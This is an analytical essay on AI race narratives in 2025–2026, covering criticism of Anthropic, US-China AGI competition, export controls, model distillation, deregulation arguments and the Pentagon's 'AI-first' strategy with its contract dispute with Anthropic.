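On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The organisers' specific charges included that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitments and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’*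 (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The first signatories included Nobel laureates, campaigners for a pause, a few people who run AI companies, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all have objected to the racing itself. The statement is unfair to say that Anthropic weakened its policy "quietly", since the company published the new version with a long explanation. The central charge is harder to answer, because Amodei agrees that his company's lead speeds up the field. He and the signatories disagree about whether Anthropic's good influence on competitors makes up for that.

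Amodei had already changed his advice on speed by September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, however, objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on a plan from the company that was winning. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up.

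Nine months after Anthropic said it could not promise to hold back alone, it was holding back releases alone. This is some evidence that competition left the company more freedom than its February policy implied. The evidence is limited because Anthropic did not pause development, and Amodei still calls halting development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can also use unreleased models to improve its next ones. In early December it was too soon to tell whether competitors would also pause releases or use the time to overtake Anthropic.

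### How far the expectations were right

The best defence of everyone in this story is that they were largely right about the technology. In the cybernetics scare, American officials feared a computer network that the Soviets never built. OpenAI's founders feared machines that could match experts, and by late 2026 such machines existed in many fields:

- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day.
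- When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of its real freelance projects to a professional standard. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%.
- On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

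Models were still uneven. Epoch AI found in November that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task taken from its work. But anyone who dismissed the founders' 2015 forecasts as hype was badly wrong.

Spending produced much of this progress. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that between 60% and 95% of the gains in language models over the previous decade came from more computing and data, and the rest from better algorithms. The algorithms also depended partly on money, because researchers need computing to test ideas. The estimate does not cover the newest methods. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, earlier spending on models is now also speeding up research.

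Fear of rivals most likely brought these capabilities forward by some years rather than making them possible. The scaling laws would have held whatever anyone believed about DeepMind. Google had money, its own chips and a laboratory trying to build AGI before OpenAI existed, and useful products would have attracted investment without the rivalry. The speed-up may still matter a great deal if safety research needs time that extra funding can't easily replace. The founders would also be partly responsible for the early arrival of capabilities they had correctly predicted.

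### How investors could still lose

Investors are betting instead that AI companies will earn enough to repay the cost. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, estimated that this would require customers to spend about $600 billion a year on AI, far more than they were spending then. He started from the roughly $150 billion a year that he expected Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, to earn from data centres. He doubled it because chips are only about half of a data centre's cost, and doubled it again because the companies renting the computing need a profit margin.

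Revenue has since grown very fast. Anthropic's sales were $41 million in 2023, about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to its prospectus as summarised in *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The company lost about $104 billion in those nine months, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting effect of its rising value. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

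Investors were already counting on much more growth. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, and they valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times a full year of sales at that rate. Sales could fall short of investors' expectations even if the models keep improving. If several companies offer models of similar quality, customers can switch, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to the users. The race makes this more likely, since each company spends heavily to keep its rivals from gaining a lead that customers would pay for. Some of the evidence of demand is also circular. Google and Amazon, for example, own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what investors put into AI comes back as revenue for the companies building data centres.

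Telephone companies went through something similar in the late 1990s. Executives and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and companies laid fibre-optic cable to match. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Many of the companies went bankrupt, although the internet became as important as they had said it would. Later firms bought their cables cheaply and used them for decades. If AI companies failed in the same way, their investors would have less to sell, because much of their money goes into chips that newer ones may outclass within a few years.

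## The claim that China is racing for AGI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would build AGI first, and by 2024 some American officials were making a similar argument about China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to win a race for AGI. One member said that China was already racing. The Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI, and Chinese companies soon had models only months behind the best American ones. But there is much less evidence that the government was trying to build AGI first.

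### What the commission knew about Chinese aims

The AGI programme was the commission's top recommendation. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, recommended that Congress fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also called for the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill the programme's orders first.

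Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI". His colleague Michael Kuiken said more vaguely in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", and that the United States had to get there first.

Most of the commissioners' evidence about China concerned subjects other than AGI. They cited the State Council's 2017 plan, a 2024 initiative called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy, and heavy spending on chips. One estimate put state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, and a national fund had just raised another $47.5 billion. Critics searched the entire annual report of nearly 800 pages and found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommended the American programme.

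Much of what the commissioners did report suggested that China was behind. They quoted Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese companies trailed American ones by at least two years, and an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They also made some basic mistakes, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defining AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human minds at every task. Those are different goals, and the people running a crash programme would need to know which one to pursue.

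A proposal by Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, would have been better evidence for the claim. In March 2023 he urged the Chinese government to give AGI the standing of "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. He was asking for something like a Manhattan Project for AGI, twenty months before the American commission did. But Zhu, like the Soviet cyberneticians, was seeking support he did not yet have, and there is no public sign that the government adopted his proposal in that form.

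Kuiken's argument could be right even if China was not racing. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, waiting for proof that China is racing may be a worse mistake than racing unnecessarily, as Wohlstetter argued about missiles. But racing as a precaution can alarm the rival, and the commissioners did not ask whether a declared American race would lead China to race too.

The commission soon moved on from its AGI proposal. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), its next annual report called for a national effort in quantum technology, on the similar ground that whoever led would gain power over the digital economy. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to models. Radio Free Asia (2026)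 lists the report's main AI proposals as security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses and a check that chip exports to China do not leave American buyers short, and does not list an AGI programme. By then American companies had made much of the progress that the commission had wanted the government to fund.

### DeepSeek and the American AI Action Plan

Two months after the recommendation, many Americans took a new Chinese model as proof that China was racing for AGI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding research, staff and buying the chips. The investor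 Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement from which people drew larger conclusions. It showed that a Chinese company could come within months of the best American models while using fewer chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said openly that his goal was AGI. But he had not built R1 under a state programme, and he had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese leaders noticed him at about the same time as everyone else. Liang attended a meeting hosted by Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 was released, and Xi met him and other business leaders in February.

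In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan did not adopt the commission's AGI programme. Most of its more than 90 actions dealt with other matters, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, American open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and exports of American AI to allies. Officials still called this a race for "global dominance", but much of it was a contest over whose technology people would use, which is closer to what the Chinese government said it was doing.

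That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to give scientists AI tools built on the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. In his order, he compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The decision would make little sense for anyone who believed that China was close to AGI and that the first country to build it would dominate the other.

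American politicians kept talking about a race anyway. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported that members of both parties at a June 2026 hearing supported keeping the American lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What Chinese plans and budgets show

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks Americans have mistaken which race China is in. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* he describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines than sheer scale. A month later he told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, described three priorities:

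- **Efficiency.** Developers try to get more from each chip. Many of their models use only part of the network for each piece of text, and some store numbers less precisely to save memory.
- **Adoption.** Companies release open-weight models that anyone can adapt. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.
- **Physical uses.** Planners favour robots, cars and drones, which suit China's factories. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

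Government documents mostly support this reading. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets without building the world's best model. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the AI+ initiative as an effort to put AI into every sector. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds the same priority in the five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", although Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-rated language models. The planners also worried repeatedly about jobs, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

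*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC's own researchers, takes a similar view of Chinese strategy. It describes how Chinese factories that use AI produce data that developers can use to improve the next models. It warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if American controls keep it from getting the best chips for training.

Chinese spending also looks small for a race to AGI. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and social media companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese state had more money available, including a new $138 billion venture fund, but Chan says a key target for that money is robotics and other physical AI.

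Chan attributes China's approach partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and it is hard to know how much of it is choice. A government that can't win on scale has good reason to say it prefers to compete in another way, and it might change its mind if its developers had as many chips as Google's. The spending shows that China was not matching the American effort, but we can't tell from it what Chinese leaders would do with more chips and capital.

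### The evidence that China wants AGI

The newest official evidence is half a sentence in the March 2026 plan, in which the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium also thinks the word "explore" suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that building ever-larger models is the only route to AGI.

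The translation is disputed. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant pointed out that the Chinese phrase had been in AI plans since 2017 and could simply mean general-purpose AI. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions would be general-purpose even if it weren't better than people at everything. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than earlier documents because it sets the country's priorities and affects officials' chances of promotion. Both could be right, since officials who want to fund AGI research can still cite a vague phrase in an important plan as Beijing's approval.

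The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, makes a stronger case. It argues that Xi described frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power in 2018, that Beijing and several provinces began AGI initiatives from 2020, and that the State Council tied AGI to its modernisation targets in 2025. It also argues that Americans are wrong to treat spreading AI through industry as an alternative to frontier research, because the Party wants each to support the other. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI+ targets rule out an interest in AGI, but the argument relies on repeatedly reading the disputed phrase as AGI across the documents.

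China may also be pursuing AGI by methods that Americans are not watching. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET at Georgetown University, reports that Chinese scientists, with state support, are pursuing several alternatives to large language models, including systems modelled more closely on the brain. If one of them worked, a comparison of spending on data centres would not have shown it. Arcesati argues in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, though she thinks its plans contain a lot of hype.

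Some Chinese companies are plainly trying to build AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are close enough to the best American ones that their ambitions can't be dismissed. In a one-party state, the government would also have access to a company's breakthrough, whatever its original intentions. This is probably the best argument for taking the claim seriously, because it does not depend on looking for hints in official documents. It does not support Helberg's wording, though, because American companies were also racing for AGI and few people would have called that a US government programme.

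### Whether the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepted that China has large ambitions in AI, but found little evidence that its leaders were seeking AGI to gain decisive power over the United States. He argued that the story of a race had spread from the American technology industry to politicians of both parties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of it in a 2024 essay, warning that the free world had to reach superintelligence before China did. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that the story would make cooperation on safety harder and could lead China to start racing for AGI.

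An article in The Wire China also states that China "is not presently racing towards AGI" and that it wants to cooperate on the risks of AGI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Both statements describe current policy, which could change quickly.

The critics' main difficulty is that they rely on an absence of evidence. In 1961, American analysts could use satellite photographs to confirm that there was no Soviet missile build-up, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check its private view of AGI. Outsiders would probably notice some of the chips, electricity use and well-known researchers that a very large secret programme would need, but they might miss a small programme or a recent decision by the leadership.

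The critics have a stronger case when they say that Americans made the claim before they had the evidence. A government that calls for a race because of what a rival is doing should be able to say what the rival is doing, and the commissioners could not.

### How export controls enlarged China's chip programme

China's clearest reaction to American policy has been in chipmaking. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much foreign technology, including the Taiwanese factory that made its best chips. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Chan says these measures "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese system and led policymakers to pursue self-sufficiency in almost every part of chipmaking. He describes the result as a "Manhattan Project-like"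 programme for semiconductors, whereas the one proposed to Congress was for AGI.

By 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023 Nvidia had supplied at least 90%. Part of this change came from the export controls, which removed Nvidia's best products from the market, but Chinese production was also growing. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. A laboratory in Shenzhen had also built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, which only one company in the world sells, though commercial use was probably years away.

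In the 2024 chapter that recommended the AGI programme, the USCC's commissioners wrote that export controls had helped spur China's chip industry to develop faster, but they did not apply the same reasoning to their own proposal.

China's chip programme began before the American controls. China founded the parent companies of its two largest chip factories in the 1990s and 2000, and published ambitious targets for the industry in 2014. The controls gave planners a reason to spend more and Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided. According to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), Chinese leaders have also been pressing AI developers to use domestic hardware.

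Officials imposed the controls because they feared that China would become a dangerous rival in AI. In Merton's terms, that fear was partly self-defeating and partly self-fulfilling. The controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run by leaving developers short of computing power, but they also encouraged an industry that could make China a more independent rival later. Chan supports keeping some controls, particularly on chips for the Chinese armed forces, and thinks that they will slow China but not stop it. If he is right, a few years' lead could justify the controls to anyone who expects AGI to arrive in that time, but would matter much less to anyone who expects a contest lasting decades.

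### What Chinese officials said in 2026

The way Chinese officials justified their plans offers some evidence that American talk of a race may have changed Chinese policy. In the 2026 five-year plan, the first since the chip controls, the government promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. The plan did not explain the phrase, but Trivium found an explanation in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school. To argue that China should act boldly, the newspaper listed what other governments were doing, including the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and "Project Genesis", an American programme that Trump had announced four months earlier and compared to the Manhattan Project.

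That is close to a direct link, but it concerns industrial policy. Nobody has found a comparable passage in which a Chinese official cites the American race for AGI as a reason to start one. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had also called for attention to the development of general AI before the USCC made its recommendation. It did so in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success probably did more to interest Chinese leaders in general AI than anything an American commission wrote.

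China's new plan also struck many researchers as more confident than its earlier planning. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the model a member of the "China team". The article also quoted Xi's call for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI.

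Chinese diplomats have been careful in how they talk about superintelligence. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American summary of their talks used "super intelligence" where earlier documents would have said "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson neither adopted the term nor objected to it. According to People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said China respected the American choice and that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed.

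People close to the government can be blunter. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that month that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", as *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports. Gao holds no government office, although an American looking for proof of a race could easily quote him as speaking for the Chinese state. He was also promising to stop another country from dominating AI, which a country could try to do by giving its models away.

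### How the leader can supply the follower

Racing ahead may also help the rival keep up, through a technique called distillation. Developers send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. They don't need to steal anything from inside the stronger model, and the company that built it has already paid for the expensive discoveries.

By April 2026 Anthropic had published a report on large-scale distillation campaigns that it attributed to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, which found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models and that American firms were helping to supply Chinese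 developers with training data. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) calls distillation a major reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing.

The accusations are credible, since three competing companies have described much the same thing. It is less certain how much of China's success distillation explains. Chan accepts that distillation is serious but argues that it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese researchers have published real innovations that their American colleagues recognise. The House report attributes more of that success to distillation. American officials and companies have an interest in that explanation, because it suggests that Chinese success really comes from American work.

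Distillation weakens the usual case for racing. Suppose Chinese developers can reproduce each American model six months after its release. If American companies then double their speed, Chinese models also improve twice as fast and remain six months behind. The American lead in ability does grow, because six months now covers more progress. But Chinese developers also get better AI sooner than they would have without the race. The Soviet Union benefited similarly from spying on the atomic bomb project, though American AI companies sell access to their models.

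The view that most Chinese progress comes from distillation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China is about to win. A developer that learns mainly by copying the leader will find it hard to overtake, and its progress should slow if the leader slows down. American officials who hold this view therefore have less reason to fear a pause at home than they usually suppose. If Chan is right that Chinese developers are innovating on their own, a pause would be riskier.

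To slow the copying of American models, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff in the leading AI companies and, when those staff find a breakthrough, to arrange exclusive use of the model before its public release. Until then, other developers could not copy the model's answers. However, the company would lose sales by holding the model back, and Chinese officials might find a secret American model more alarming than one they could test.

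The House committee also worried about Chinese models coming into the United States. Its chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. Their first recommendation was to "build the American alternative". This version of the race is about whose models other people use, and China had already taken the lead in some places.

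### The race as an argument against regulation

American companies and officials have used the race to argue against safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to stay ahead. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and described how authoritarian regimes misused AI. The next month OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan had set the same date for leading the world in AI, and OpenAI was using that goal as a warning, much as Schmidt had.

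In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries. In June 2026 a panel in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* heard that American leaders often cite the race to explain why they are limiting regulation and trying to produce more energy.

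Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that even if the race is real, deregulation would make a country safer only if three things were true. The country's lead would have to last, regulation would have to slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed would have to improve security by more than the missing safeguards harmed it.

On the first point, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Elbaum cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, so the gap seems to have stopped closing. Both figures come from a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, and Chan reports a clearer American lead on harder work such as long programming tasks. Abiri is right that leads in AI have been short. A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI systems start to speed up AI research, as Amodei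 believes they have.

His second point, that clear rules often help innovation, is weaker. His example is environmental standards for cars. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is a good reason to doubt that safety rules would ruin the AI industry, but it does not show that they would speed it up. A rule that delayed each new model by three months for testing would clearly hurt a company whose rivals were only a few months behind.

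The third point is the most persuasive. Abiri argues that weaker rules make it easier for criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that companies competing to build AGI will have less time to make sure they can control it. These dangers extend beyond the country that deregulates. Each government can also cite the other's haste as a reason to remove its own safeguards, which is what the title of his article means.

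China's experience counts against the claim that regulation makes a country lose races. By 2024 the government required companies to put public chatbots through a security review, which meant testing them on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and training them to refuse thousands of others, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Two months after the USCC said that these rules might hold Chinese models back, DeepSeek released R1. But the rules mostly covered what chatbots could say in public and did not restrict what developers did in the laboratory, so they are a poor guide to how much strict safety tests during development would slow developers down.

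## The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His order, a six-page memorandum to senior officials and commanders, was one of three on AI, data and innovation that the department issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In most of the earlier cases, officials made a claim about a rival before asking for money or new rules, but Hegseth took the race for granted and simply issued the rules.

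### A race without a named rival

The word "race" appears five times in the Department of War memo, once in the phrase "AI arms race", which Paul Scharre had urged officials to avoid. But Hegseth did not name China, Russia or any other country, and he mentioned "adversaries" and "the enemy" without describing anything they had built or planned. He sent a classified annex, so he may have had better evidence than he gave in public.

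He was more specific about the cause of the race, which he said was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. By this account, the armed forces are racing partly to keep up with American companies and would have a reason to hurry even without a rival. In the Richardson model, this reason is part of the domestic push g. This is also the part of his argument that outsiders could check, and AI models did improve very quickly in 2026.

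Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in adopting military AI, and he wanted to use that lead to go faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that is further ahead can take more care and still win.

In August Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, warned at an event in Washington that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the country did not lead in AI. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported this under a headline saying that China could overtake the United States. The headline is stronger than the remarks the agency quoted, in Russian translation, which were about what would happen if the United States did not lead.

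Hegseth argued for speed because the United States was ahead, and Michael because it might fall behind. If both are reasons to accelerate, better intelligence about China would make little difference to the policy.

### How the race became rules

Hegseth reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Several of his orders follow from this:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose suppliers.
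- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- An office that refuses to share data with the department's chief AI office has seven days to justify itself.
- Officials will review the funding of exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include standard language allowing "any lawful use".

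The 30-day rule makes the military's schedule for adopting AI depend on competition among AI companies. If Google releases a model early to get ahead of OpenAI, the Pentagon's deadline also comes earlier, and testers have at most a month to find the model's faults.

The board cannot waive laws, and according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees wrote versions of the 2026 defence bill requiring the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI and to set up teams to oversee it. But many safeguards, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, are department policy rather than law. Hegseth did not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any of it.

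The rule about exercises is a small example of a promise–requirement cycle. A commander who thinks AI would add nothing to an exercise now has a financial reason to include it. Hegseth also wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, but usage is easy to raise by ordering people to use a system. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who will only look at work that staff have run through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but the rule raises usage figures whether or not the work improves.

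Hegseth also told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either risk. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend. If Hegseth used the word in that sense, he was telling commanders to accept AI that might not reliably follow their intentions. He may instead have meant agreement among plans and policies, since he uses "aligned" and "aligns" that way elsewhere in the memo.

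### The seven lead projects

Hegseth chose seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. Each has one leader who reports progress monthly, and each was due to give its users a first demonstration by 9 July 2026.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
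| Ender's Foundry | AI-driven simulations keep US forces ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries" |
| Open Arsenal | Engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Planners replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results they can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

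Hegseth did not explain the name Ender's Foundry, but it evidently comes from *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel by Orson Scott Card, and presumably refers to the combat training in the book. A boy called Ender fights what he believes are simulated battles against an alien species, then learns that the battles were real and that he has destroyed the aliens' home world. Humans had attacked because they expected another invasion, which the aliens were not planning.

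Project Grant deals most directly with how a rival reacts. Officials may learn more about a rival's intentions by applying pressure and studying the response than by guessing, but the pressure may also provoke the behaviour they are trying to deter.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether all seven projects met the July deadline, because the project leaders report to two senior officials and not to the public. GenAI.mil is the easiest to follow. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department launched it in December 2025, a month before the memo. An anonymous official cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) later said that the Pentagon had brought in a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which is well inside the 30-day limit.

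But installing a model quickly does not make it useful. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's email or other software, and the official could not build agents with it. In July, however, the department's AI office had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may have varied.

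Targeting also shows signs of progress. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software that resembles what Hegseth wanted from Agent Network, though it may belong to another programme.

Hegseth did not say how much the strategy would cost. He planned to fund it from the 2025 tax and spending law and a departmental reserve, and to rely on the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were investing in AI. The largest related request that followed was the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, and Congress had not provided most of that money by late November.

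Pentagon officials have kept setting short deadlines. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on new deadlines for a command that will not open until late 2027.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The contract rule caused the most trouble because Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, would not accept it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

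In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The dispute therefore predated the January memo, which turned the demand into a rule for every supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a judgement that could change as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because AI made possible new kinds of spying that existing law was not written to address. Both restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using its models.

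Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. This applied the argument about rivals to companies, since another company would do the work if Anthropic held back. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

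Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that they were "very close".

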